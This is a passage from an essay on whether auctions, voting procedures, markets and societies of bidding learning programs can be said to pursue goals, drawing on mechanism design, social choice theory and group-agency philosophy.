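*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score meant to avoid this problem. The score builds on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what the system does, and it measures how much the attribution helps.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and sees which one holds the cheese. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

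1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here, this means going towards the cheese with some fixed probability p. Using the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Find the p that best predicts the real mouse, which is 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
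4. Subtract the same figure for pure guessing, which is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score depends on which facts the utility function may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues admit that if it may refer to the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the highest score, just as every f maximises u. They therefore allow the researcher to consider only utility functions that leave the actions out. The mouse's utility concerns the cheese, and the direction the mouse runs matters only as a way of reaching the cheese.

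To see whether this helps with auctions, suppose that a painting is always worth 10 to one of Ruth and Sam and 7 to the other, that each is equally likely to be the one who values it more, and that both bid honestly. The auction's action is to name a winner. Let the utility be what the painting is worth to the person who ends up with it. The scores are then as follows:

| Rule | What happens after the auction | Score |
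|---|---|---|
| Highest bid wins | the clerk delivers to the winner | 0.69 |
| Ruth always wins | the clerk delivers to the winner | 0 |
| Highest bid wins | the clerk always delivers to the loser | 0.69 |
| Highest bid wins | the clerk tosses a coin | 0 |

The first two rows show that the measure, unlike the utility u, can distinguish a rule that serves efficiency from one that ignores it.

In the third row, the score is 0.69 even though the painting always goes to the person who values it less. MacDermott and colleagues explain that they score a system that reliably minimises a quantity like one that reliably maximises it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. They mention that one could attach a minus sign to such cases, which would make the score −0.69. Even with the minus sign, the score describes the rule together with its surroundings, because the rule is the same in the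 first, third and last rows and only the clerk differs.

The measure also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to, and that choice is awkward for auctions. The mouse's movement is plainly different from the cheese, but naming Ruth as the winner is hardly different from Ruth's having the painting. If the utility function may refer to who has the painting, the rule "Ruth always wins" scores 0.69. If it may also refer to the bids, every deterministic rule scores 0.69. To get an informative answer, we have to say in advance that we are interested in total value, and then we have not read the goal off the rules.

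MacDermott and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did. More policies reach a broader goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy pursues it. If the goal were only to give the painting to somebody who values it at 5 or more, both Ruth and Sam would qualify, and a rule that met the goal every time would score 0.

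Xu and Rivera (2024) take another approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They ask whether a policy looks more like the best response to a *sparse* reward, one that only a few situations provide, than like a policy picked at random. The utility u is not sparse, because it rewards the right outcome in every state. In their simplest tests, they could often recognise reward-seeking policies because these kept more destinations within reach and seldom stayed in place. A single auction has no later steps in which a policy could show this behaviour.

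### Roberts' theorem

A much stronger result seems to favour reading goals off rules. Economists already knew that VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy while maximising total value. In 1979 Kevin Roberts asked what else a rule could do if honesty is to be a dominant strategy. He assumed the following:

- There are at least three possible outcomes, and the rule selects each of them for some reports.
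- A participant's values for the outcomes may be any numbers at all, in any combination.
- Participants can pay or receive money, and each cares about the value of the outcome minus the payment.

Under these conditions, there must be a weight wᵢ for each participant, none negative and not all zero, and a constant c(x) for each outcome x, such that the rule always selects an outcome with the highest

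c(x) + w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x).

Economists call such a rule an *affine maximiser*. When the constants are zero, equal weights give the efficient rule of VCG, and a positive weight for only one participant makes that participant a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that dictatorship would be the only possibility without money.

Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, use the example of a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park. Suppose Ruth and Sam are the only residents.

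| | Opera house | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's value | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Sam's value | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | 7 | **10** | 8 |
| Total if Ruth counts double | **13** | 12 | 11 |
| The same, with a constant of 4 for the park | 13 | 12 | **15** |

With suitable payments, nobody can gain by lying under any of the rules in the last three rows. If Ruth counts double and there are no constants, she pays half of what Sam loses by not getting his favourite. She would pay 3.5 for the opera house, 1.5 for the park and nothing for the school, leaving her gains of 2.5, 1.5 and 2 respectively. The opera house is best for her, so she has no reason to lie.

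Suppose a mayor doesn't care about total value. She wants a rule under which nobody can gain by lying and each project has a chance. She might find one by trial and error, or buy one from a consultant without asking how it works. Roberts' theorem implies that anyone who studied the rule's decisions could find weights and constants that explained them all. If she also insists that the rule treat the three projects alike and the two residents alike, then by a result of Mishra and Sen it must be the efficient rule, which maximises total value even if nobody wanted it to.

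Another mayor might want to help whoever does worst by choosing the project whose lowest value is highest. With the values in the table, that is the park, which both residents value at 3 or more. No weights and constants produce this rule in general, so if she also insists on dominant strategies, she will have to accept a weighted sum, although it isn't what she wants.

Requiring honesty therefore makes the rule look like a maximiser, and this resemblance is only weak evidence of why anyone adopted it. If Ruth's weight is twice Sam's, somebody may have wanted to favour her, but we would need to know who chose the weight, and why, before calling it a goal.

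The weighted sum is also not the only quantity that such a rule maximises. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan proves that any such rule sets each participant a price for every outcome, based only on the others' reports, and always gives each participant the outcome that is best for him or her at those prices. We have seen this for Ruth. Sam's price for the opera house is zero, while the school would cost him 8 and the park 6, so the opera house is best for him too. If maximising a quantity were enough to make it a goal, the rule would have Ruth's profit, Sam's profit and the weighted total all as goals.

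*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to certain preferences that are not linear in money, if nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy. The rule must then maximise a weighted sum of what participants are willing to pay, plus constants.

### Why honesty leads to a weighted sum

Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts' proof "somewhat 'magical'". Mishra and Sen's proof is easier to follow. It begins with *neutral* rules, which treat all outcomes alike.

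If a rule selects the school, and everyone's value for the school then rises by more than their value for anything else, the rule must still select the school. Suppose the participants change their reports one at a time. While only Ruth's report changes, her prices stay the same. The school was already best for her at those prices, and her value for it has risen by more than her value for any alternative, so it is still best. The same argument then applies to Sam.

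If the rule is neutral, all that matters about an option is its value to each person, so the opera house can be written as the pair (6, 1), the school as (2, 8) and the park as (3, 5). One pair beats another if the rule would choose an option with the first pair of values over an option with the second. Mishra and Sen use the property in the last paragraph to show that whether one pair beats another can't depend on what else is available. Because there are at least three outcomes, three pairs can be available at once. So if one pair beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. The rule therefore ranks all pairs consistently.

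This ranking has three properties: a pair that is higher for everyone is better, adding the same amounts to two pairs doesn't change which is better, and the ranking has no sudden jumps.

These properties force tied pairs to lie on a straight line. Suppose (6, 1) and (2, 9) tie. Adding −2 to Ruth's value and 4 to Sam's takes us from (6, 1) to the midpoint, (4, 5), and doing it again takes us to (2, 9). Adding the same amounts to two pairs never changes their ranking, so if the first step made things better or worse, the second would do the same, and (6, 1) and (2, 9) would not tie. The midpoint must therefore tie with both. The same property makes all these lines of tied pairs parallel, and their slope gives the weights. Here Sam has to gain 2 to make up for each 1 that Ruth loses, so Ruth counts double.

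A rule that isn't neutral may favour the park independently of people's valuations, and the constants in Roberts' formula represent this. Mishra and Sen derive the general theorem from the version for neutral rules.

The assumption that values can be any numbers also matters. Mishra and Sen give an example, which they credit to earlier work, in which all values lie between 0 and 1. Applied to the city's three projects, the rule subtracts 1.5 from the opera house's total and selects the project with the highest total, with one exception. It selects the park whenever Ruth values the park at least 0.5 more than the school and Sam values the school at least 0.5 more than the park. Suppose the park is worth 0.8 to Ruth and 0.1 to Sam, while the school is worth 0.2 to her and 0.9 to him. The rule selects the park, although the school has the higher total, 1.1 against 0.9. With suitable payments,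 nobody can gain by lying. But when Ruth's and Sam's differences are small, the rule compares plain totals for the park and the school, so only equal weights on their values could fit it. Equal weights would have selected the school in this example.

### One painting and two bidders

Auctions do not meet Roberts' conditions either, because a bidder's values for the outcomes cannot be just any combination of numbers. When Ruth and Sam bid for a painting, Ruth's value for "Sam gets it" is always zero, so she has only one number to report, her value for getting the painting herself.

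Let v₁ be Ruth's value and v₂ Sam's, and suppose the rules give the painting to Ruth if v₁² ≥ v₂ and otherwise to Sam. Ruth wins if she reports at least √v₂, and then pays √v₂. Sam wins if he reports more than v₁², and then pays v₁².

| Ruth's value | Sam's value | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Ruth | 2.83 |
| 2 | 5 | Sam | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Sam | 0.25 |

Each winner pays a threshold, the lowest value he or she could have reported and still won. So neither bidder can gain by lying, as in a second-price auction. Nisan proves that for a single item, when losers pay nothing, reporting honestly is a dominant strategy exactly when a higher report never turns a winner into a loser and each winner pays the threshold.

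This rule maximises no weighted sum of values, even with constants. If it did, the weighted sums for Ruth and Sam would have to be equal wherever the rule is on the point of switching from one to the other. It is on that point when their values are 1 and 1, 2 and 4, or 3 and 9. Let c be the difference between the constants. Then

w₁ + c = w₂,
2w₁ + c = 4w₂,
3w₁ + c = 9w₂.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 3w₂, and subtracting the second from the third gives w₁ = 5w₂. Both can hold only if the weights are zero, which the theorem excludes.

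We can still describe the rule as maximising something if we compare the square of Ruth's value with Sam's value. *Non-bossy single object auctions* (Mishra and Quadir, 2014) studies rules of this type, which transform each bidder's value by a function that never falls as the value rises. The bidder with the highest result gets the item, unless every result is negative, in which case the seller keeps it. The efficient auction belongs to this class, and so does Myerson's, in which the function gives the bidder's virtual value. Mishra and Quadir prove that a truthful rule for one item belongs to the class if it satisfies a continuity condition and is *non-bossy*, meaning that no bidder can change what happens to the others without changing whether he or she wins.

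Some truthful rules do not fit even this looser description. In one of Mishra and Quadir's examples, Ruth gets the painting if her value is at least twice Sam's, Sam gets it if his value is at least equal to hers, and otherwise the seller keeps it. Suppose the painting is worth 2 to Sam. If it is worth 1 to Ruth, Sam gets it, but if it is worth 2.1 to her, the seller keeps it. The rule favours "Sam has a painting worth 2 to him" over "the seller keeps it" in the first case and does the reverse in the second. No consistent ranking of these results could explain both choices, although honesty is still a dominant strategy. The utility u fits this rule as well as it fits any other rule, but nothing more informative does.

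Less is known about sales of several different licences, as in most of the VCG examples. Bidders there have more than one number to report, but their possible values are still restricted, and Nisan writes that most of these intermediate cases are still open.

### Must a group have a consistent ordering?

Roberts' conditions force a rule to behave as if it ranked outcomes consistently. Economists had already argued over whether a society ought to do this. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow looked for a method that would turn individuals' rankings into a single ranking for the whole society. He required the social ranking to be complete and consistent, so that if society prefers gas to oil and oil to coal, it also prefers gas to coal. Majority voting fails this requirement:

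| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | gas | oil | coal |
| Second | oil | coal | gas |
| Third | coal | gas | oil |

Two of the three prefer gas to oil, two prefer oil to coal, and two prefer coal to gas, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and giving nobody dictatorial power.

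James Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected to the requirement itself. He argued that it makes no sense to call a group rational or irrational unless the group exists and has ends apart from its members. Alice, Bob and Carol each have a consistent ranking. Their votes go in a circle because of how the voting combines those rankings, and there is no further person whose preferences are confused. Buchanan saw an advantage in the circle, because no majority can impose its choice permanently if another majority can always form against it.

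Arrow replied in the second edition of his book, in 1963, that he had not simply transferred a feature of individuals to society. If votes go in a circle, the result depends on the order in which the options come up. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. The option they leave until last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the source of energy. A consistent ordering removes this arbitrary power.

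Arrow's answer gives us a reason to want a consistent method, whether or not a group can have preferences. We also want scales to give consistent readings, though scales have no preferences. Buchanan's objection still holds against anyone who infers from a consistent method that there is somebody whose preferences it expresses.

Mishra and Sen proved that, under certain conditions, a neutral rule under which nobody can gain by lying always has a consistent ordering of the kind that Arrow wanted. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the ordering uses how much people value the options, whereas he allowed only their rankings. But the ordering comes from the participants' incentives, so the city would have one even if Buchanan is right that nothing in the city, apart from its residents, could prefer a school to a park.

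### Maximising without a maximiser

Physics has older examples of the same thing. Light passing from air into water bends at the angle that minimizes its travel time between two points, and in the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat derived the law of refraction from this principle. But the light doesn't compare routes. It takes the quickest path because it changes direction at the surface by an amount that depends on its speeds in air and water.

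Paul Samuelson discussed such principles in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). He valued them because they describe a great deal of behaviour in a few words, in economics as in physics, but he warned against reading purpose into them or expecting them everywhere. For example, his own early model of the business cycle, in which investment depends on how fast spending grows, cannot usefully be described as maximising anything.

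Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley found a case in economics that is harder to dismiss, because the people in it have purposes. Their paper *Potential Games* (1996) studies games that have a single function, the *potential*, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A player who does this to increase their own payoff therefore also increases the potential.

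Suppose that two firms bottle water at no cost, and that the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If they sell q₁ and q₂, the first firm earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and the second earns q₂ times the same price. The potential is

12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

It is highest when each firm sells 4, which is also the equilibrium. The table compares this with two other quantities the firms might sell.

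| Each firm sells | Joint profit | Joint profit plus buyers' gain | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **36** | 54 | 45 |
| 4 (equilibrium) | 32 | 64 | **48** |
| 6 | 0 | **72** | 36 |

The firms together behave as if they were maximising the potential. The potential differs from their joint profit, which would be highest if they sold less, and from the total gain to firms and buyers, which would be highest if they sold more. Monderer and Shapley ask what the firms are jointly trying to maximise and say they have no answer, but they consider the potential useful because it makes the game easier to analyse.

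Perhaps there is no answer because the firms aren't jointly trying to do anything. Each wants its own profit, and the potential summarises mathematically how those two aims interact. This case is a useful test of the claim that behaving as if maximising something is enough for having a goal, since there is no designer from whom the goal could have come.

### If the prediction works, what more is wanted?

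Dennett might find this too quick. Suppose the mayor's consultant sells the city a program that nobody can read. After watching it make some decisions, an engineer estimates the weights and constants, then correctly predicts every later decision. She has found a real pattern, and the weighted sum does not merely copy the program's behaviour, as u did, because a few numbers cover infinitely many sets of reports. On Dennett's view, if a reading predicts this well, it is a mistake to ask whether some further, hidden fact would make the goal genuine.

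Even if we accept this standard, the engineer makes her successful predictions from Dennett's design stance. She uses a formula to predict which project the program will select for any set of reports. The formula doesn't mention beliefs or desires, and she could use it just as well if she thought of the program as a calculating machine. If she attributed a goal to the program, she would also have to expect it to respond if the builders misread the order or Sam turned out to have lied. The program, like the VCG auction, makes no such response.

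MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar limit on their measure. It records how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that arise, so the score can change with the mix of situations. They suggest that observing a system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues propose, may separate its true goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour.

The engineer's reading is therefore enough for a resident who only needs to know which project the program will select. That resident can think of the program as wanting the highest weighted total and will always predict the selection correctly.

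## Can a system built out of such mechanisms be an agent?

The mayor's program picks a project from the reports it receives and carries nothing over to its next decision. A company's board also decides by applying a rule to messages, since a majority rule turns the directors' votes into a decision. Yet people sue companies, hold them to their promises and say that they want things. If they are right to treat companies as agents, people can build an agent partly out of mechanisms, and a larger system might pass tests that a single auction fails.

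### The discursive dilemma

Alice, Bob and Carol must decide whether to give Joan, a junior academic, a permanent post. They agree that she should get it if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher, and not otherwise. In an example from Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, the members of such a committee hold these views:

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Permanent post? |
|---|---|---|---|
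| Alice | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, traces it to a problem that legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed in courts. Most of the judges may find that a contract forbade an act, and most may find that the defendant did it, while most also find that he is not liable.

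List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When questions are linked in this way, no voting procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any votes, as long as each member's answers are complete and consistent
- always produce complete and consistent answers for the group
- give every member equal weight
- settle each question only by the votes on that question, and in the same way for every question.

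The committee could demand a larger majority. With three linked questions, a majority of more than two thirds rules out contradictions. In a committee of three, though, that means unanimity, and this committee would then have no answer to any of its questions. It could also give some members more weight, but List and Pettit object that this is undemocratic and wastes what the other members know. They recommend dropping the last requirement, so that the votes on some questions can settle others.

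Under a *premise-based procedure*, the members vote on Joan's research and her teaching, and the decision follows from the results. She gets the post, though two of the three members oppose it. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on the post. She doesn't get it, and the committee needs a further rule to decide which of her supposed failings to give as the reason. A *distance-based procedure* selects the consistent set of answers that differs least from the members' own answers. Here three sets tie, with four differences each, so it needs a further rule too.

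The group can even reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Suppose the post has a third condition and each member thinks Joan fails a different one. All three oppose her appointment, but for each condition two of them think she meets it, so a premise-based committee appoints her.

### A group that corrects itself

List and Pettit argue from such cases that some groups are agents in their own right. We cannot predict the committee's decisions from its members' opinions alone, because the same opinions lead to different decisions under different procedures. We can predict them better by asking what follows from the committee's other judgements, as we would with a person who tries to be consistent. On their view, a group that keeps its judgements consistent does something that none of its members does.

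However, a premise-based vote doesn't correct anything, because the members never vote on the post itself and so no contradiction appears. The procedure is a fixed function from votes to decisions, like the outcome function of an auction, and it would go on appointing candidates whom every member opposes. Pettit prefers a more flexible method, in which the members vote on everything, look at the results, and discuss which judgement to change before they vote again. They then notice the contradiction and can remove it in several ways. They may decide that two good papers don't make a good researcher, or that they have been too hard on Joan's teaching.

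A single meeting may not be enough to make a group an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together for a goal, but Pettit does not count them as a group agent. Nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done if the child had been stranded on a crumbling cliff instead. We could only guess what such helpful people would have thought of. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, and it keeps those procedures when its members leave.

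A committee is a better candidate for agency when it belongs to an organisation that keeps its past judgements. Suppose a university has recorded that Joan is a good teacher. If a later committee wants to refuse her a teaching prize on the grounds that she is a bad teacher, somebody can point to the record, and the university has to revise one of the two judgements. Without the record, each committee could be consistent while the university contradicted itself from one year to the next.

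### Members who vote for the result they want

Moen objects that members often don't vote as they think. Suppose Bob and Carol care mainly about keeping Joan out, and the committee uses the premise-based procedure. Bob thinks she is a good researcher, but if he says so, she gets the post, so he votes against her on research as well as teaching. Carol also votes against her on both. The committee then rejects Joan as neither a good researcher nor a good teacher, although two of the three members think she is a good researcher and two think she is a good teacher.

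If the committee instead votes directly on the post, Bob and Carol simply vote no, and the decision is the same. Now suppose they care more about the committee's verdict on Joan's research and teaching than about the post. Under the premise-based procedure they vote honestly and she gets it. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Moen expects them to vote for her appointment, so that the committee's reasons come out favourable. He concludes that what the members care about determines the result, while the procedure makes no difference:

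| | Bob and Carol care about the post | Bob and Carol care about the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | refused | awarded |
| Conclusion-based | refused | awarded |

If so, we can explain the committee's decisions by looking at its members, without supposing that the group has a mind. Moen thinks the same of the discussions Pettit describes, because their outcomes reflect bargaining among the members, who change the votes they care about least.

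Lying can also give a group beliefs that no member holds. Moen imagines a political party in which all three members know that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two oppose cutting emissions, one because of the economy and the other because of individual liberty. If the party has to derive its policy from its stated beliefs, both have a reason to vote that greenhouse gases don't cause warming, and this becomes the party's position. Dennett allows that we can attribute a false belief to an agent if something in its surroundings misled it, but here the evidence was plain to everybody in the party. Moen argues that to understand the error we have to stop treating the party as an agent and look at why its members lied.

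List and Pettit discussed strategic voting before Moen raised it as an objection, and they suggest two remedies. One is for the group to choose a procedure that suits what its members care about. If they care only about the post, for instance, they can vote on it directly, and nobody gains by lying. Moen replies that their preferences would have produced the same result anyway. He adds that when members care about different things, the only procedures that always reward honesty are degenerate, such as letting one person decide everything.

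The other remedy is to change what the members want. If colleagues think well of people who vote honestly and badly of people who don't, voting honestly may become each member's best option. Moen doubts this because the members would have to know each other's real opinions, want each other's approval, and disapprove of dishonest votes. In his examples, most of the voters vote dishonestly and like the result, so they have little reason to disapprove.

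He may be too pessimistic about honesty. Many people in the Barcelona and East Anglian experiments were more honest than their own interests required, even though they were strangers who would never meet again. Committee members usually have to keep working together. But neither experiment suggests that a group could rely on everyone to be honest.

The table also depends on Bob and Carol caring about the same thing. If Bob cares about the post and Carol about the reasons, Moen's account of how each kind of member votes implies that the procedure changes the outcome. Bob lies about Joan's research under the premise-based procedure and she is refused, whereas under the conclusion-based procedure Carol and Alice both vote for her and she is appointed.

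Moen is arguing about whether a group's attitudes reduce to its members' attitudes, and a group could pursue a goal even if they did. If every director of a company wants it to make money and votes accordingly, the directors' attitudes explain the company's aim, but the company may still notice a loss and change its prices. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, claims that calling groups agents doesn't help us to predict or explain what they do, though he doesn't deny that we may be right to hold some of them responsible for it. He also allows that members may lie because they think it best for the group, as Bob may if he sincerely believes that the university would be worse off with Joan.

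His argument has more force against a group that depends on particular people. If three directors run a company entirely by their own wishes, they are like the person who operates Pettit's robot by remote control, and they are the agents rather than the company. Replacing them is a way to test whether this is so. If the company goes on honouring its contracts, serving its customers and trying to make money under people who have never met the old directors, its aims were not only theirs.

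### Does the functional account admit too much?

Pauer-Studer makes the opposite complaint. List and Pettit define an agent functionally, only by how a system uses its goals and representations. She points out that on this account the group's voting procedure is only a mechanical device, judged only by whether it works. Their robot also meets the definition, although she thinks we can attribute beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically. List and Pettit later add that a group agent must be able to reason and reflect, but she thinks they do not connect this requirement to the functional account.

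On her alternative, a group is an agent because it understands itself as committed to certain principles, and it chooses a procedure in light of them. A court might vote on the premises because it owes the parties reasons, while a sports club might see no need to. Since the group must already be an agent to choose a procedure, the procedure can't make it one.

This seems too demanding as an account of goal pursuit, since a mouse looks for cheese without any principles. Pauer-Studer is describing something closer to a person, whom others can hold to account. But her question about who chooses the procedure is worth asking of any group. If the university imposes the premise-based vote on its committees, they will go on making appointments that all their members oppose, whereas a board that can amend its own voting rules can stop doing so. Such a board adapts when its mechanism has effects it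 did not expect. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation, and the designer had to do it for the VCG auction.

### A society of bidders

Company directors have goals before they join the board, so it is hard to tell how much of a company's pursuit of a goal is really theirs. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a decision-maker out of simpler programs that bid against each other in Vickrey's second-price auctions. The paper begins from the idea that "the society of agents is itself an agent".

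In John Holland's *bucket brigade* of 1985, programs already bid for the right to act, and the winner paid its bid to the program that had acted before it. In 1996 Eric Baum observed that each program ought to bid the total future reward that its action would lead to. But Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that programs adjusting their bids this way would reach the best behaviour for the whole system.

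They consider a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, gets a reward and moves to a new state. The best *policy* is the one that brings the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For example, suppose a workshop has a rough stone. It can sell the stone for 6, or cut it and sell the gem for 10 at the next step, when money is worth nine tenths as much. Cutting the gem again would ruin it.

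One component can cut and another can sell. Write Q for the total reward the workshop will get if a given component acts now and the best choices follow:

| State | Q if the cutter acts | Q if the seller acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rough stone | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 6 |
| Gem | 0 | 10 |

If every component bids its Q, the highest bidder is the one that should act. The cutter wins the rough stone and the seller wins the gem, so the workshop follows the best policy. If each component's value for a state were defined as its Q, honest bidding would be a dominant strategy, for the reason Vickrey gave.

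But then somebody would have to work out every Q in advance, and there would be nothing left for the components to find out. So Chang and colleagues let the components trade. Whoever wins an auction earns

reward + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this one),

where γ is the discount, here 0.9. The cutter buys the rough stone in order to sell the gem, and its value for the stone depends on what others will bid for the gem. For this reason honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, but it is still a Nash equilibrium for every component to bid its Q. If the task must end after a fixed number of steps, this is the only equilibrium that remains after repeatedly removing every strategy that some other strategy matches or beats in all cases.

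The payments are flawed because the cutter receives the highest bid for the gem, while the seller pays only the second-highest. Since the cutter has no use for a gem, the seller can bid 30 and pay nothing. The cutter would then value the rough stone at 27. If rough stones sold for 20, the workshop should sell the stone at once, but the cutter would outbid the seller and the workshop would end up with a gem worth 10. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

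Their remedy is to make at least two copies of every component. Two sellers then both value the gem at 10, so when they bid honestly, the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the cutter receives what the winner pays. Their main theorem is that, in a society with such copies, it is a Nash equilibrium for every component to bid its Q, and each winner pays what it bid. In the workshop, every component then makes zero profit.

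The theorem guarantees a good equilibrium, but there can also be bad ones. In an example from the same paper, one component has a value of 1 and the other a value of 2, but they bid 100 and 0. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the component with the lower value keeps winning. In theory, copies don't remove this equilibrium, because a copy that bid 0 would also have to pay 100 to win. Chang and colleagues expected the added competition to keep learning programs away from such outcomes, and tested this on small problems. Each component's bidding rule was a neural network that learned from that component's profits.

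| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choose one of four actions, which pay 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | With copies, bids came closest to the true values |
| Walk along six positions to a reward at the far end | Without copies, no society found the best policy |
| Move back and forth between two positions to collect rewards | Without copies, the society could get stuck at one of them |
| Open a door and reach a green goal, then a blue one when the reward moves | The society adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills |
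| Turn and shift distorted pictures of digits until another program can read them | Average score of 0.933 out of 1 |

In the walking task, copies were not always enough, because the networks drew their bids partly at random and two copies seldom bid exactly the same amount. When the previous winner received the highest bid and the buyer paid the second-highest, the component that walked the wrong way still outbid the one that walked the right way. The society learned fastest when the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the previous winner received that same amount, so that the transaction created no money.

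Chang and colleagues suspect that the society adapted quickly to the blue goal because each component learns only from its own transactions, so a change in one need not disturb the rest. Fewer of the society's network weights changed than the single learner's, and they changed by less, but Chang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. These results show that the scheme can work, but they come from test problems from 2020 and comparison methods of the same period, so they give little evidence of how well it would do against later methods or on harder tasks.

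### Whose goal is the reward?

If the society was trying to get the reward, something in it must have had that goal. The auctions are a poor candidate because they follow the same second-price rule in the societies that got stuck as in those that succeeded. The reward signal is also a poor candidate because it only determines what counts as success, as the score does in a football match.

The components do adapt their bids in response to their profits, and in equilibrium each bid is an estimate of the reward the whole society will get. This is a closer link to the goal than anything in a VCG auction, because losses correct the estimates. A component that pays 9 for a state and gets 5 from it learns to bid less, whereas Sam and Tom made no such loss when they overstated their values for the licences. But a component isn't trying to raise the society's reward, and the cutter profits as much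 when a bubble raises the price of a gem as when somebody really wants it.

The remaining candidate for an agent is the whole society, including its learning. When the reward moved from the green goal to the blue one, the bids changed and the society went to the blue goal, much as a mouse learns that the cheese has moved. The society passes the tests of correction and counterfactual adaptation as well as the mouse does. If the engineers switched off the learning, the bids would become a fixed function of the state, and the society would be like the finished systems that Kenton and colleagues decline to call agents.

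The two bottled-water firms also behave as if they were maximising something, their potential, but nobody thinks that they jointly pursue it. We define this potential from the firms' own payoffs, so at equilibrium they reach its highest point whatever those payoffs are. The society's reward, however, is independent of what its components earn, so the society can fail to maximise it. The societies without copies did fail, while their components were doing well for themselves. Nothing inside those societies detected the failure, and the engineers had to add the copies. The society therefore seems to pursue the reward only as far as its payments make the components' profits depend on it.

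Pettit's paper on the elements of group agency describes a similar arrangement in ant colonies. A colony acts for discernible goals much as a single animal does, though each ant does its part more or less mechanically. Pettit doubts that people could form an agent in this way, because they act on purpose. They have to accept the parts an organisation gives them, even if only for the wages.

### Markets that push back

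No one assigns buyers and sellers their roles, yet markets can seem to resist interference. When a government caps a price, queues form, quality falls and buyers pay extra on the side. When it bans a trade, the goods move through middlemen. When a currency collapses, people trade in foreign money or barter. Trade continues by a new route each time, which looks like the persistence and plasticity that Braithwaite and Nagel saw in goal-directed behaviour.

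Suppose a town's bakers make 60 loaves a day, and people want to buy 100 − 10p loaves at a price of p coins. The price settles at 4 coins. The government then caps it at 2, and people want 80 loaves. If everybody minds an hour's wait as much as losing 2 coins, the queue grows until the wait is an hour. Paying 2 coins and waiting an hour is as bad as paying 4 coins, so people again want 60 loaves.

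| | Buyer pays | Baker receives | Loaves sold | Time lost in queues each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4 coins | 4 coins | 60 | none |
| Cap, with a queue | 2 coins and an hour | 2 coins | 60 | 60 hours |
| Cap, with side payments | 4 coins | 4 coins | 60 | none |

The old price has come back in another form, but we can explain every step without giving the market the goal of restoring it. Each person in the queue is there to get bread, and a baker who takes 2 coins under the counter wants the coins.

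This reply isn't enough, because a worker who cares only about wages still helps make up a company. The difference is that a company has directors and procedures for deciding how to meet its aims when something goes wrong. Pettit therefore calls the bond market only a network of traders, although people say it punishes governments that borrow too much. A government can make an agreement with a bank, which can keep it or break it, but not with the bond market, because nobody can make promises on the market's behalf.

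One kind of evidence that could decide between the two readings is what happens when a recovery would benefit people together but no one acting alone. The queue wastes 60 hours a day, and the same buyers could get the same bread by taking numbered tickets in the morning. No buyer can bring this about by leaving home later, because that person would only miss the bread. If the market were trying to get bread to people efficiently, the waste would be a failure for it to correct. If traders are pursuing their own ends, the waste should last until somebody finds a way to profit from ending it. The bottling firms fit the second reading, since each firm's own interest kept it from producing the output that would have been best for firms and buyers together.

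We could also compare the size of the response with how much the people responding gain from it. If traders act only out of self-interest, they should make side payments when these are worth more than the risk of a fine, and not otherwise, however severe the shortage. A market with a goal of its own should respond to a severe shortage in some other way when side payments aren't worthwhile, including ways that cost the traders money.

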